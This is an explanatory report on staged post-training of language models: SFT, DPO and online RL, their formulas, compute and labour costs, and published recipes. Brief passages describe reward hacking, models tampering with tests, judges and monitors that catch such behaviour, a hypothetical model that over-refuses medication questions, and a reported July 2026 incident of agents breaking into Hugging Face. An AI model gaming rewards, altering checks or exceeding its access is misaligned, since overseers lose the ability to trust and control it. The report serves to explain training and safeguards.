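# Staged alignment training: what supervised, offline and online methods cost and what each achieves

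## The training methods and how they are arranged in stages

Staged alignment training is the standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions helpfully and safely. Developers train the model in several stages, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the checkpoint (the saved weights) that the previous stage produced. The stages that follow a model's initial training on a large corpus of text are together called post-training. Three kinds of stage are common. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In offline preference optimisation, it learns from a stored set of comparisons between answers. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), it writes new answers as it trains and receives a reward for each. Developers disagree about how many of these stages a model needs, in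 what order and in what proportion.

### What a pretrained model does

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

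Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's weights. In later formulas, $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that chooses actions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to make real text, most of it from the web, as probable as possible.

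After pretraining, a model contains a great deal of information but answers questions badly. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. The base model was working as trained, since web pages do run on like that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different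 goal from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely.

Suppose a user writes, "I have had a headache for three days and keep taking ibuprofen. Is that safe?" A base model might continue with a second forum post from someone with the same complaint, or with an advertisement for a clinic, because both are likely to follow such text. A good assistant would mention the daily limit on the packet, ask about other medicines and list the symptoms that call for a doctor at once. The base model may well contain all of that information, so Lambert describes post-training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. He expects this description to hold for light post-training and to fit less well where developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

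### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT someone has to write the good answer. The training set $D_{\text{SFT}}$ consists of prompts paired with such answers, and the loss is the cross-entropy, or negative log-likelihood, of the written answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the pairs in the training set. If the model gives the next word of the headache answer a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. This is the same loss as in pretraining, applied to chosen data. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, and a team of about 40 contractors wrote the answers. SFT sets have since grown, and models now write much of them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes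 millions of samples whose answers came from the company's own specialised checkpoints.

Supervised fine-tuning provides a target for every token, but the loss gives the number in "no more than 1,200 mg a day" the same weight as a comma. Each example also contains only one answer and doesn't show what to avoid. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, adds that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct wording. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

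### Comparisons, and a reward learned from them

So the next kind of data is the comparison. The SFT model answers the headache question twice. One answer gives the dose limit and the warning signs; the other offers reassurance and suggests a larger dose. A labeller marks the former as better. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference between scores matters:

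$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. Equal scores give an even chance; a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88. A reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, estimates the hidden score. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a distribution over tokens, and it learns by minimising

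$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing except beside the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs to compare. The labels are noisy. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model is therefore a proxy for what people want, and a model trained hard enough against it may learn to exploit its errors. For example, it might learn that a long list of warnings scores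 well whatever the question. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward in ways that defeat its purpose.

The standard precaution is a charge for straying. The goal of preference training becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

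in which $x\sim D$ now means a prompt from the training set, $y\sim\pi_\theta$ an answer that the current model writes, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier checkpoint and normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the current model's answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was under the reference model costs about 0.3 points of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

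### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without training a separate reward model and without generating any text during training. It needs the stored pairs and a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive its loss from the KL-penalised objective. Write $u_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta$ times the rise in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model:

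$$u_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The formula is the reward-model loss with $u_\theta$ in place of the score. The language model acts as its own reward model, and an answer's implicit reward is how much training has raised its probability. When training starts from the reference model, $u_\theta$ is zero for both answers and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then makes the careful headache answer more likely and the reckless one less likely. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

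The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, describes changes to DPO partly meant to stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely. Adjusting the loss cannot remove another limit, which is that the stored pairs may not cover problems that develop during training. For example, if the model begins to refuse all questions about medication after a thousand updates and no stored pair contains such a refusal, the data offer no direct correction.

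### Online reinforcement learning

In online RL the model answers the headache question afresh at each step. A reward scores what it wrote, and an update makes the better answers more likely. The data requirement is oddly light at this point: InstructGPT's RL stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, because the labelling had already gone into the reward model. The machinery is heavier. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same book, counts the policy, the reward model and the frozen reference model, plus a fourth network under some algorithms. He writes the basic update as

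$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely, and $A$ is the advantage, a measure of how much better the answer was than average for that prompt. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate $A$ and how they keep the steps small.

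Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network, the critic or value model, to predict the reward to come at each token, and derives a per-token advantage $A_t$ from the difference between prediction and outcome. It maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

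The average is over prompts and over answers sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the model as it was when it generated them, and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The clip function limits $\rho_t$ to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops increasing the objective once the token is 20 per cent more likely than it was at sampling. Implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token.

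The critic is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dispensed with it in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the group's own average serves as the yardstick:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If four answers to a question about headaches score 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8, their mean is 0.3 and their advantages are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and −1.1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the greeting gets the same advantage as the dose, whereas SFT has a separate target at each position. If all the answers score the same, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes to the update only through the KL term, which GRPO places directly in the loss.

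The original version also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified as a source of bias. If a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the division roughly triples the advantages when seven attempts succeed but only doubles them when four do. This shifts weight towards problems where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail and, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, away from the evenly split ones, from which the model can learn most. The 2025 paper also criticised GRPO for averaging the loss over each answer's length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. It removes both normalisations, leaving the plain difference from the group mean given above.

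*DeepSeekMath* also shows that all these methods multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In DPO it is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one, and in GRPO it depends on the advantage. The methods also differ in where the answers come from and what scores them.

### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse

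Offline and online training differ in how often the copy of the model that writes the answers is updated. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this with one number, $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of that copy. Training is fully online at $s=1$, offline if the copy never changes after the start, and semi-online in between, where the paper tries values of 5, 10 and 100. DPO is called an offline method because people mostly use it that way, but its formula allows any of these settings. The model writes several answers, one with a higher reward and one with a lower reward form a pair, and the DPO loss applies to that pair just as it would to a pair from a file.

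Data are "on-policy" if the model being trained wrote them and "off-policy" if they came from any other source, including a person, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues caution that this distinction is related but not identical to the offline–online one. A stronger model could write new demonstrations throughout a training run, and the data would be fresh but off-policy. Offline data can also be on-policy at first. In the DPO procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the stored pairs come from the checkpoint at which training begins, so they are on-policy for the first update and become more off-policy with each update after it. Even PPO drifts slightly off-policy when it takes several steps on one batch, which is why its objective contains the ratio $\rho_t$.

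A reward is verifiable if the score comes from a mechanical check, such as a matching final answer or a passing software test, and learned if it comes from a model. No mechanical check exists for the headache answer as a whole, so it needs a reward model or a language model acting as judge. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a judge that grades helpfulness and safety against written rubrics. The choice of reward is independent of the algorithm. Lanchantin and colleagues ran both DPO and GRPO with an answer-checker on mathematics problems and with a reward model on ordinary user requests. The subject doesn't determine the kind of reward either, since *DeepSeekMath* uses a trained reward model to score mathematics. A mechanical check can also reward a correct answer reached without useful reasoning, which is why Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their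 data.

Rejection sampling, a common technique, falls between these categories. The model writes many answers to a prompt, a reward model or a checker selects the best, and the model then trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss. The training answers are therefore the model's own, at least at first. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the predecessor of Llama 3, describes a variant in which only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, sampled its own answers, and the smaller models trained on those answers too. The data was originally on-policy for the largest model but off-policy for the smaller ones. Unlike DPO or GRPO, rejection sampling leaves bad answers out of training instead of training the model to make them less likely.

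### How the usual arrangement changed

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the published arrangements from 2022 onwards.

| Year | Model and developer | Order of stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | SFT → reward model → PPO |
| 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Reward model → rejection sampling → SFT → DPO, in six rounds |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | SFT → DPO → online RL with verifiable rewards |
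| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Brief SFT → RL on reasoning → SFT on selected samples → final RL |
| 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | SFT → separate specialist models → distillation into one model |

The distillation in the last row is on-policy, which means the student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a specialist teacher assigns to each token. Developers also still use the older arrangements. Among the 2026 models that Lambert and Timbers review, Kimi K2.5 goes from SFT to joint RL on text and images, and MAI-Thinking-1 stays closer to the pattern of DeepSeek-R1.

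### Four views, and what would decide between them

These arrangements reflect four views. The first is that developers should use the full sequence of SFT, DPO and online RL, because each stage adds something the others lack. The second is that they should stop after SFT and DPO, because these offline methods provide most of the benefit with far less complexity. The third is that online RL should be the main stage, with supervised training as a short preparation for it. The most recent view is that developers should train specialist models separately and merge them by distillation, rather than try to teach everything in a single run.

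Choosing among the views requires several measures, since no single one covers everything people want from an assistant. Preference ratings record how often people, or a judge model in their place, choose one model's answers over another's. Safety behaviour includes refusing harmful requests and not inventing facts. Capability means success at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Self-correction is the ability to find and fix mistakes in one's own answer. Compute is the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of processor time.

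A model can improve on one measure without improving on others. In 2022 labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respect, but tests for social bias showed no significant improvement, and scores on some language benchmarks dropped until Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text back into the RL stage. They also asked labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. Labellers can prefer an answer about ibuprofen for its warmth even when it gets the dose wrong. Many controlled comparisons of training methods use mathematics or code, where a program can mark the answers, and a gain there is at best indirect evidence about medical advice.

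## What each stage costs and how the cost is counted

Developers measure what a training stage requires in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs), GPU-hours and people's time. The number of FLOPs depends only on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. GPU-hours are the number of processors multiplied by the hours a run holds them. They track the bill more closely than FLOPs do, because a rented processor costs the same whether it is calculating or waiting. Neither measure includes the time people spend writing and comparing example answers, so a stage can rank low on one measure and high on another.

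### Operations per token

To process one token, a language model multiplies nearly every weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so a forward pass (the calculation that turns a text into next-token probabilities) costs about $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, because at every layer the program calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs for the layer below. Per token, then,

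$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 2N + 4N = 6N, \qquad C_{\text{generate}} \approx 2N, \qquad C_{\text{score}} \approx 2N$$

Scoring here means running a finished text through a frozen model of the same size, such as the reference model or a reward model. These approximate formulas leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the formulas underestimate the compute needed for very long rollouts (complete answers or agent episodes that the model generates during training).

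This example uses a model with $N = 7\times10^9$ parameters, 10,000 prompts and 1,000-token answers, and ignores prompt tokens. SFT on one answer per prompt trains on 10 million tokens, which takes $6 \times 7\times10^9 \times 10^7 = 4.2\times10^{17}$ operations. DPO trains on two stored answers per prompt and also runs both through the reference model, which takes $8N$ operations per token over 20 million tokens. GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt generates 80 million tokens, scores them with the reference model and trains on them, which takes $10N$ operations per token.

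| One pass over 10,000 prompts | Generation | Scoring | Training | Total | Relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | none | none | $4.2\times10^{17}$ | $4.2\times10^{17}$ | 1 |
| DPO, two stored answers | none | $2.8\times10^{17}$ | $8.4\times10^{17}$ | $1.1\times10^{18}$ | 2.7 |
| GRPO, eight rollouts, mechanical reward | $1.1\times10^{18}$ | $1.1\times10^{18}$ | $3.4\times10^{18}$ | $5.6\times10^{18}$ | 13 |
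| GRPO, eight rollouts, reward model of equal size | $1.1\times10^{18}$ | $2.2\times10^{18}$ | $3.4\times10^{18}$ | $6.7\times10^{18}$ | 16 |

GRPO uses more compute than SFT mostly because it trains on eight answers per prompt instead of one, which multiplies the compute by eight. Generating and scoring the answers multiplies it by a further 1.7. Rejection sampling with the same eight answers and the same reward model would take about $2.7\times10^{18}$ operations, six times as many as SFT. This is fewer than GRPO needs because the model trains only on the best of the eight answers. A developer who makes several passes over stored DPO pairs can compute the reference model's probabilities once and reuse them. GRPO doesn't allow this saving because each pass uses new rollouts.

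The reward model's share of the compute depends on its size. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion, so scoring an answer took about 3 per cent as much compute as generating it. With a judge of 70 billion parameters, processing all 80 million tokens in the example would alone take $1.1\times10^{19}$ operations, twice as many as the whole GRPO pass. A learned reward model must also be trained. One pass over 10,000 pairs takes $8.4\times10^{17}$ operations for a model of 7 billion parameters, and later runs can reuse the result as long as it remains accurate.

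### Why GPU-hours tell a different story

Even in pretraining, two model layouts can differ much more in training time than in operations. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* compares layouts for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights. To reach the same loss, a layout with such blocks in every layer needed about 6 per cent more operations and about 37 per cent more time than the chosen layout.

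Generation widens the gap because a model that is writing an answer must finish each token before it can start the next. When a model trains on a written answer, every token is known in advance, so the processor reads a layer's weights from memory once and applies them to thousands of tokens together. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second and reads roughly 3.35 terabytes a second from memory. The example model occupies 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Reading it takes 4.2 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.014 milliseconds, so the processor spends more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for memory. Writing about 300 answers at once would make the two times equal, because the answers share each reading of the weights. But each unfinished answer needs its own store of intermediate results, the key–value cache, and with long answers these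 caches fill the memory before the batch reaches that size.

Suppose training and scoring reach 20 per cent of the processor's peak speed and generation reaches 5 per cent. The first figure is realistic, since Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for the pretraining of Beam, an open-weight model for coding and agent work. The SFT run in the example then takes 35 minutes on one processor. The GRPO pass with a mechanical reward takes over 12 hours, about 21 times as long. Generation takes up half of that time, though it accounts for only a fifth of the operations.

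Ordinary mixed-precision training also needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which comes to 112 gigabytes for the example model before it processes any text. A separate copy for generation, a reference model and a reward model add 14 gigabytes each. PPO's critic adds another 112 if it is as large as the policy. SFT just fits on one H200, a processor with 141 gigabytes, whereas PPO needs at least two before it generates any text. Mixture-of-experts models need even more memory relative to their computation. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, which is the $N$ in the formulas, but all 501 billion have to be in memory.

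### Waiting for long rollouts

An answer to the question about headaches takes seconds or minutes. Agent tasks, in which the model runs commands and reads the results, take far longer. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, presents Microsoft AI's measurements from a million rollouts, one day of a production run:

| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
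| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If the trainer waits for a whole batch before each update, one slow rollout holds up every processor in the run, so the slowest rollouts affect training time more than the median does. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes and only 2 per cent lasted more than an hour, yet in about one training step out of five, at least one contributing rollout had taken over six hours.

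Developers therefore let generation and training overlap. In asynchronous training, one group of processors generates rollouts continuously while another updates the weights and sends each new version to the first group, even in the middle of an answer. Beam's tokens were on average five versions old by the time the trainer used them, which makes the training slightly off-policy. Asynchronous training also adds some operations that the formulas leave out. When new weights arrive during a long agent episode, the model has to start its next turn by reprocessing everything written so far, because the stored intermediate results were computed with the old weights. Reflection also set deadlines for rollouts and discarded those that missed them.

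Overlap doesn't remove all the waiting. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports several RL experiments on coding tasks, run for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries. All the runs were asynchronous or nearly so, but in each one the trainer ran short of rollouts and sat idle for between 30 and 74 per cent of the time. In the run with the least idle time, generation already had three times as many processors as training, and the trainer still reached only 10.5 per cent of peak speed. To avoid waiting for slow rollouts, the system in that run started more than it needed and dropped the unfinished ones once a batch was full, which discarded 60 per cent of the rollouts it had started.

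The worst case had a different cause. GLM-5 solved 55 per cent of the problems on every attempt, so its answers to those problems all had zero advantage and the system filtered them out after generating them. A badly chosen set of tasks can therefore waste as much hardware as bad engineering. Partly for this reason, Reflection cut a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million, removing tasks its model found too easy or too hard. A count of operations per token includes none of this work.

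### Graders, sandboxes and monitors

Rollouts need somewhere to run and something to score them. A model that edits software works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that in principle keeps it from affecting anything outside, and each rollout needs at least one. Beam's training kept up to 110,000 rollouts in progress at once. When Chen and colleagues tried 960, some sandboxes failed and others took an hour to start because the experiment had exceeded the limits of its account with the provider. Reducing the number to 96 solved that problem but slowed generation. Pausing a slow rollout and resuming it later also has drawbacks, since the sandbox must keep running in the meantime and the updated model has to continue from half-finished edits that it might never have made. Sandboxes run mostly on ordinary processors, so GPU-hours usually don't include their cost.

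A mechanical check such as a software test takes little compute. Where no test exists, or the model could tamper with it, developers use a language model as grader, which takes $2N$ operations for each token it reads or writes, where $N$ is now the size of the grader. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes coding tasks in which an agentic grader assessed both the model's approach and whether its code passed. Reflection reduced the compute its judge needed by calling it only for rollouts that had passed the automated check and, on coding tasks, by showing it only the final code change. If the judge found reward hacking, the rollout lost its credit for correctness.

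Developers also monitor rollouts for misbehaviour, usually by having a second model read the first model's reasoning. According to Lambert, OpenAI put the overhead of such monitoring at about 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In the 12-hour example, where generation takes half the time, monitoring every rollout at that rate would add about 10 per cent to the run, which is a moderate overhead for a safety measure and less than a large grader would add.

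### The labour behind stored data

Offline methods avoid nearly all of this machinery during training, but the earlier table did not count the operations needed to produce their data. If the model itself writes the two answers for each DPO pair, generation adds $2.8\times10^{17}$ operations, and a judge of equal size that reads both adds as much again. These additions raise DPO's total from 2.7 to 4 times that of SFT. A judge with 70 billion parameters would use $2.8\times10^{18}$ operations to read the pairs, more than twice as many as the DPO training itself. Similarly, if a 70-billion-parameter model writes the answers for SFT, writing them takes over three times as many operations as training the 7-billion-parameter model on them.

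When people label the data, their time matters far more than computation. Suppose a labeller needs five minutes to read two answers about painkillers, perhaps look up a dose, and choose the better answer. Labelling 10,000 pairs would then take about 830 hours, while the DPO run takes an hour and a half of processor time. The labels can be reused, though, whereas fresh rollouts are mostly useful for only a few updates. A developer can train on the same pairs again with other settings, or use them to train a reward model that scores millions of later answers.

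Choosing between DPO and online RL partly means choosing what to pay for. The cost of online RL is nearly all hardware when a mechanical check scores the outputs, but a learned reward adds the cost of the labels used to train it.

### When PPO's critic repays its cost

PPO uses roughly twice as much compute per token as GRPO because it also runs and trains a critic. With a critic as large as the policy and no reference model, PPO needs about $16N$ operations per token ($2N$ for generation, $6N$ for training the policy and $8N$ for running and training the critic), compared with $8N$ for GRPO. However, the critic may reduce the number of rollouts a run needs.

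Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested this trade-off at Scale AI in over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size (the number of rollouts behind each update) and how heavily PPO relied on its critic. Heavy reliance, called bootstrapping, replaces much of the eventual outcome with the critic's prediction of it, which reduces random variation but introduces the critic's errors.

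Their analysis compares the direction of an update with the direction that would really raise the expected reward fastest. Let $g$ be the true direction and $\hat g_B$ the estimate from $B$ rollouts. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 when they agree completely, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the agreement that the method would reach with unlimited rollouts and $\nu$ measures its noise. More rollouts shrink the noise term but can never lift the result above $c$. To see the consequence, give PPO $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, and GRPO $c=0.95$ and $\nu=1{,}000$ (invented values, for illustration). With 100 rollouts PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.29. With 10,000 PPO has stalled at 0.80 and GRPO has reached 0.91, and the two cross at around 2,100.

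In simulated control tasks, where about two million rollouts gave a good estimate of the true direction, measured values followed the formula closely. Noise also rose with task length. When Wei and colleagues lengthened episodes of a simulated running task from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 to 4,032, as expected of a method that spreads a single reward evenly over every action.

The language-model runs followed the same pattern. On mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16, and GRPO equalled or beat every PPO variant at 1,024 and above. On tasks in a computer terminal, with a 4-billion-parameter model, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO needed 91 GPU-hours at a batch of 128 to match what GRPO achieved in 342 GPU-hours at 512. At a batch of 2,048,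 GRPO reached the same scores as PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less compute.

Based on the operation count, we would expect a saving of about half. The measured saving is smaller because generation made up about 80 per cent of GRPO's GPU-hours on the terminal tasks, and generation takes the same amount of compute with or without a critic. The case for using extra computation to learn from each rollout gets stronger as rollouts become longer and need more compute.

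All the scores in this study measure capability, and the critics had access to material hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution or the tests that would grade the task. Open-ended conversation, such as comforting an anxious patient, has no reference solution, so a critic for it may well be less accurate and less often worth the resources it uses. The terminal comparison also relies on a single training run for each setting.

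### From a rounding error to the largest item

In 2022 post-training took far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of the largest InstructGPT model and 60 for its PPO stage, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or $8.6\times10^{19}$ operations.) The two stages together used less than 2 per cent as much compute as pretraining. PPO used about 12 times as much as SFT, which is close to the ratio in the worked example, though partly by coincidence, since the runs differed in algorithm, data and number of passes.

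Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December 2026, sets RL beside pretraining for three later models, in GPU-hours:

| Model | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5 per cent |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimated) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

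The models ran on different processors, so only the ratios are comparable across rows. Beam's technical report confirms the inputs to Lambert's calculation: 6,144 processors for just under four weeks of pretraining, and 10,500 for four weeks of RL. But it describes the larger number as the capacity the RL jobs reached (1,920 processors for training and 8,576 for generation), not as an average. The 7.1 million hours may therefore be an upper limit, and the true ratio may be lower than "over 1.7 times". RL would still have used more processor time than pretraining if it averaged only 60 per cent of that capacity. The often-quoted figure of 100 million rollouts includes preliminary runs and the final distillation. The report's infrastructure section counts more than 80 million in the twelve production jobs.

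The ratio for Inkling 2 Small depends on a guess about how many processors pretraining used. Lambert explains that Thinking Machines Lab disclosed that pretraining took under three days but not the number of processors, so he assumes about 1,500. If pretraining used 2,048, as the RL run did, the ratio would be about 3, and RL would still have used more compute than pretraining.

The shift is smaller when measured in operations, as Lambert also notes, because generation takes up so much of RL's time. Beam gives a rough idea of how much smaller. More than four-fifths of its RL processors generated rollouts, and those that updated the weights account for at most 1.3 million GPU-hours, roughly a third of what pretraining took. The big run trained Beam's agentic expert on mathematics, science, programming and tool use, so the compute mostly didn't go to alignment in the everyday sense. A separate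 expert learned safety and conversational behaviour before Reflection merged the two.

Only outside estimates exist for the largest companies. SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute falls from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training, including RL, rises from 5 to 55 per cent. Lambert reproduces these numbers and marks the later quarters as estimates. The numbers cover whole companies, presumably including failed and experimental runs, so they do not give the ratio for any single model. The direction of the shift matches what Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab have published. If the estimates are even roughly right, how much online RL to do has become the most expensive decision in building a frontier model.

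## The case for the full sequence of stages

Three teams have published detailed recipes built on the idea that each stage of post-training supplies something the next one needs. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams are at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the Rufus-Air team is at Amazon. Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL with verifiable rewards teaches judgment.

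RL depends on SFT because GRPO needs some attempts at a prompt to score higher than others. Suppose a task is pass-or-fail and the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $G$ independent attempts. The chance that the group contains at least one success and one failure is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

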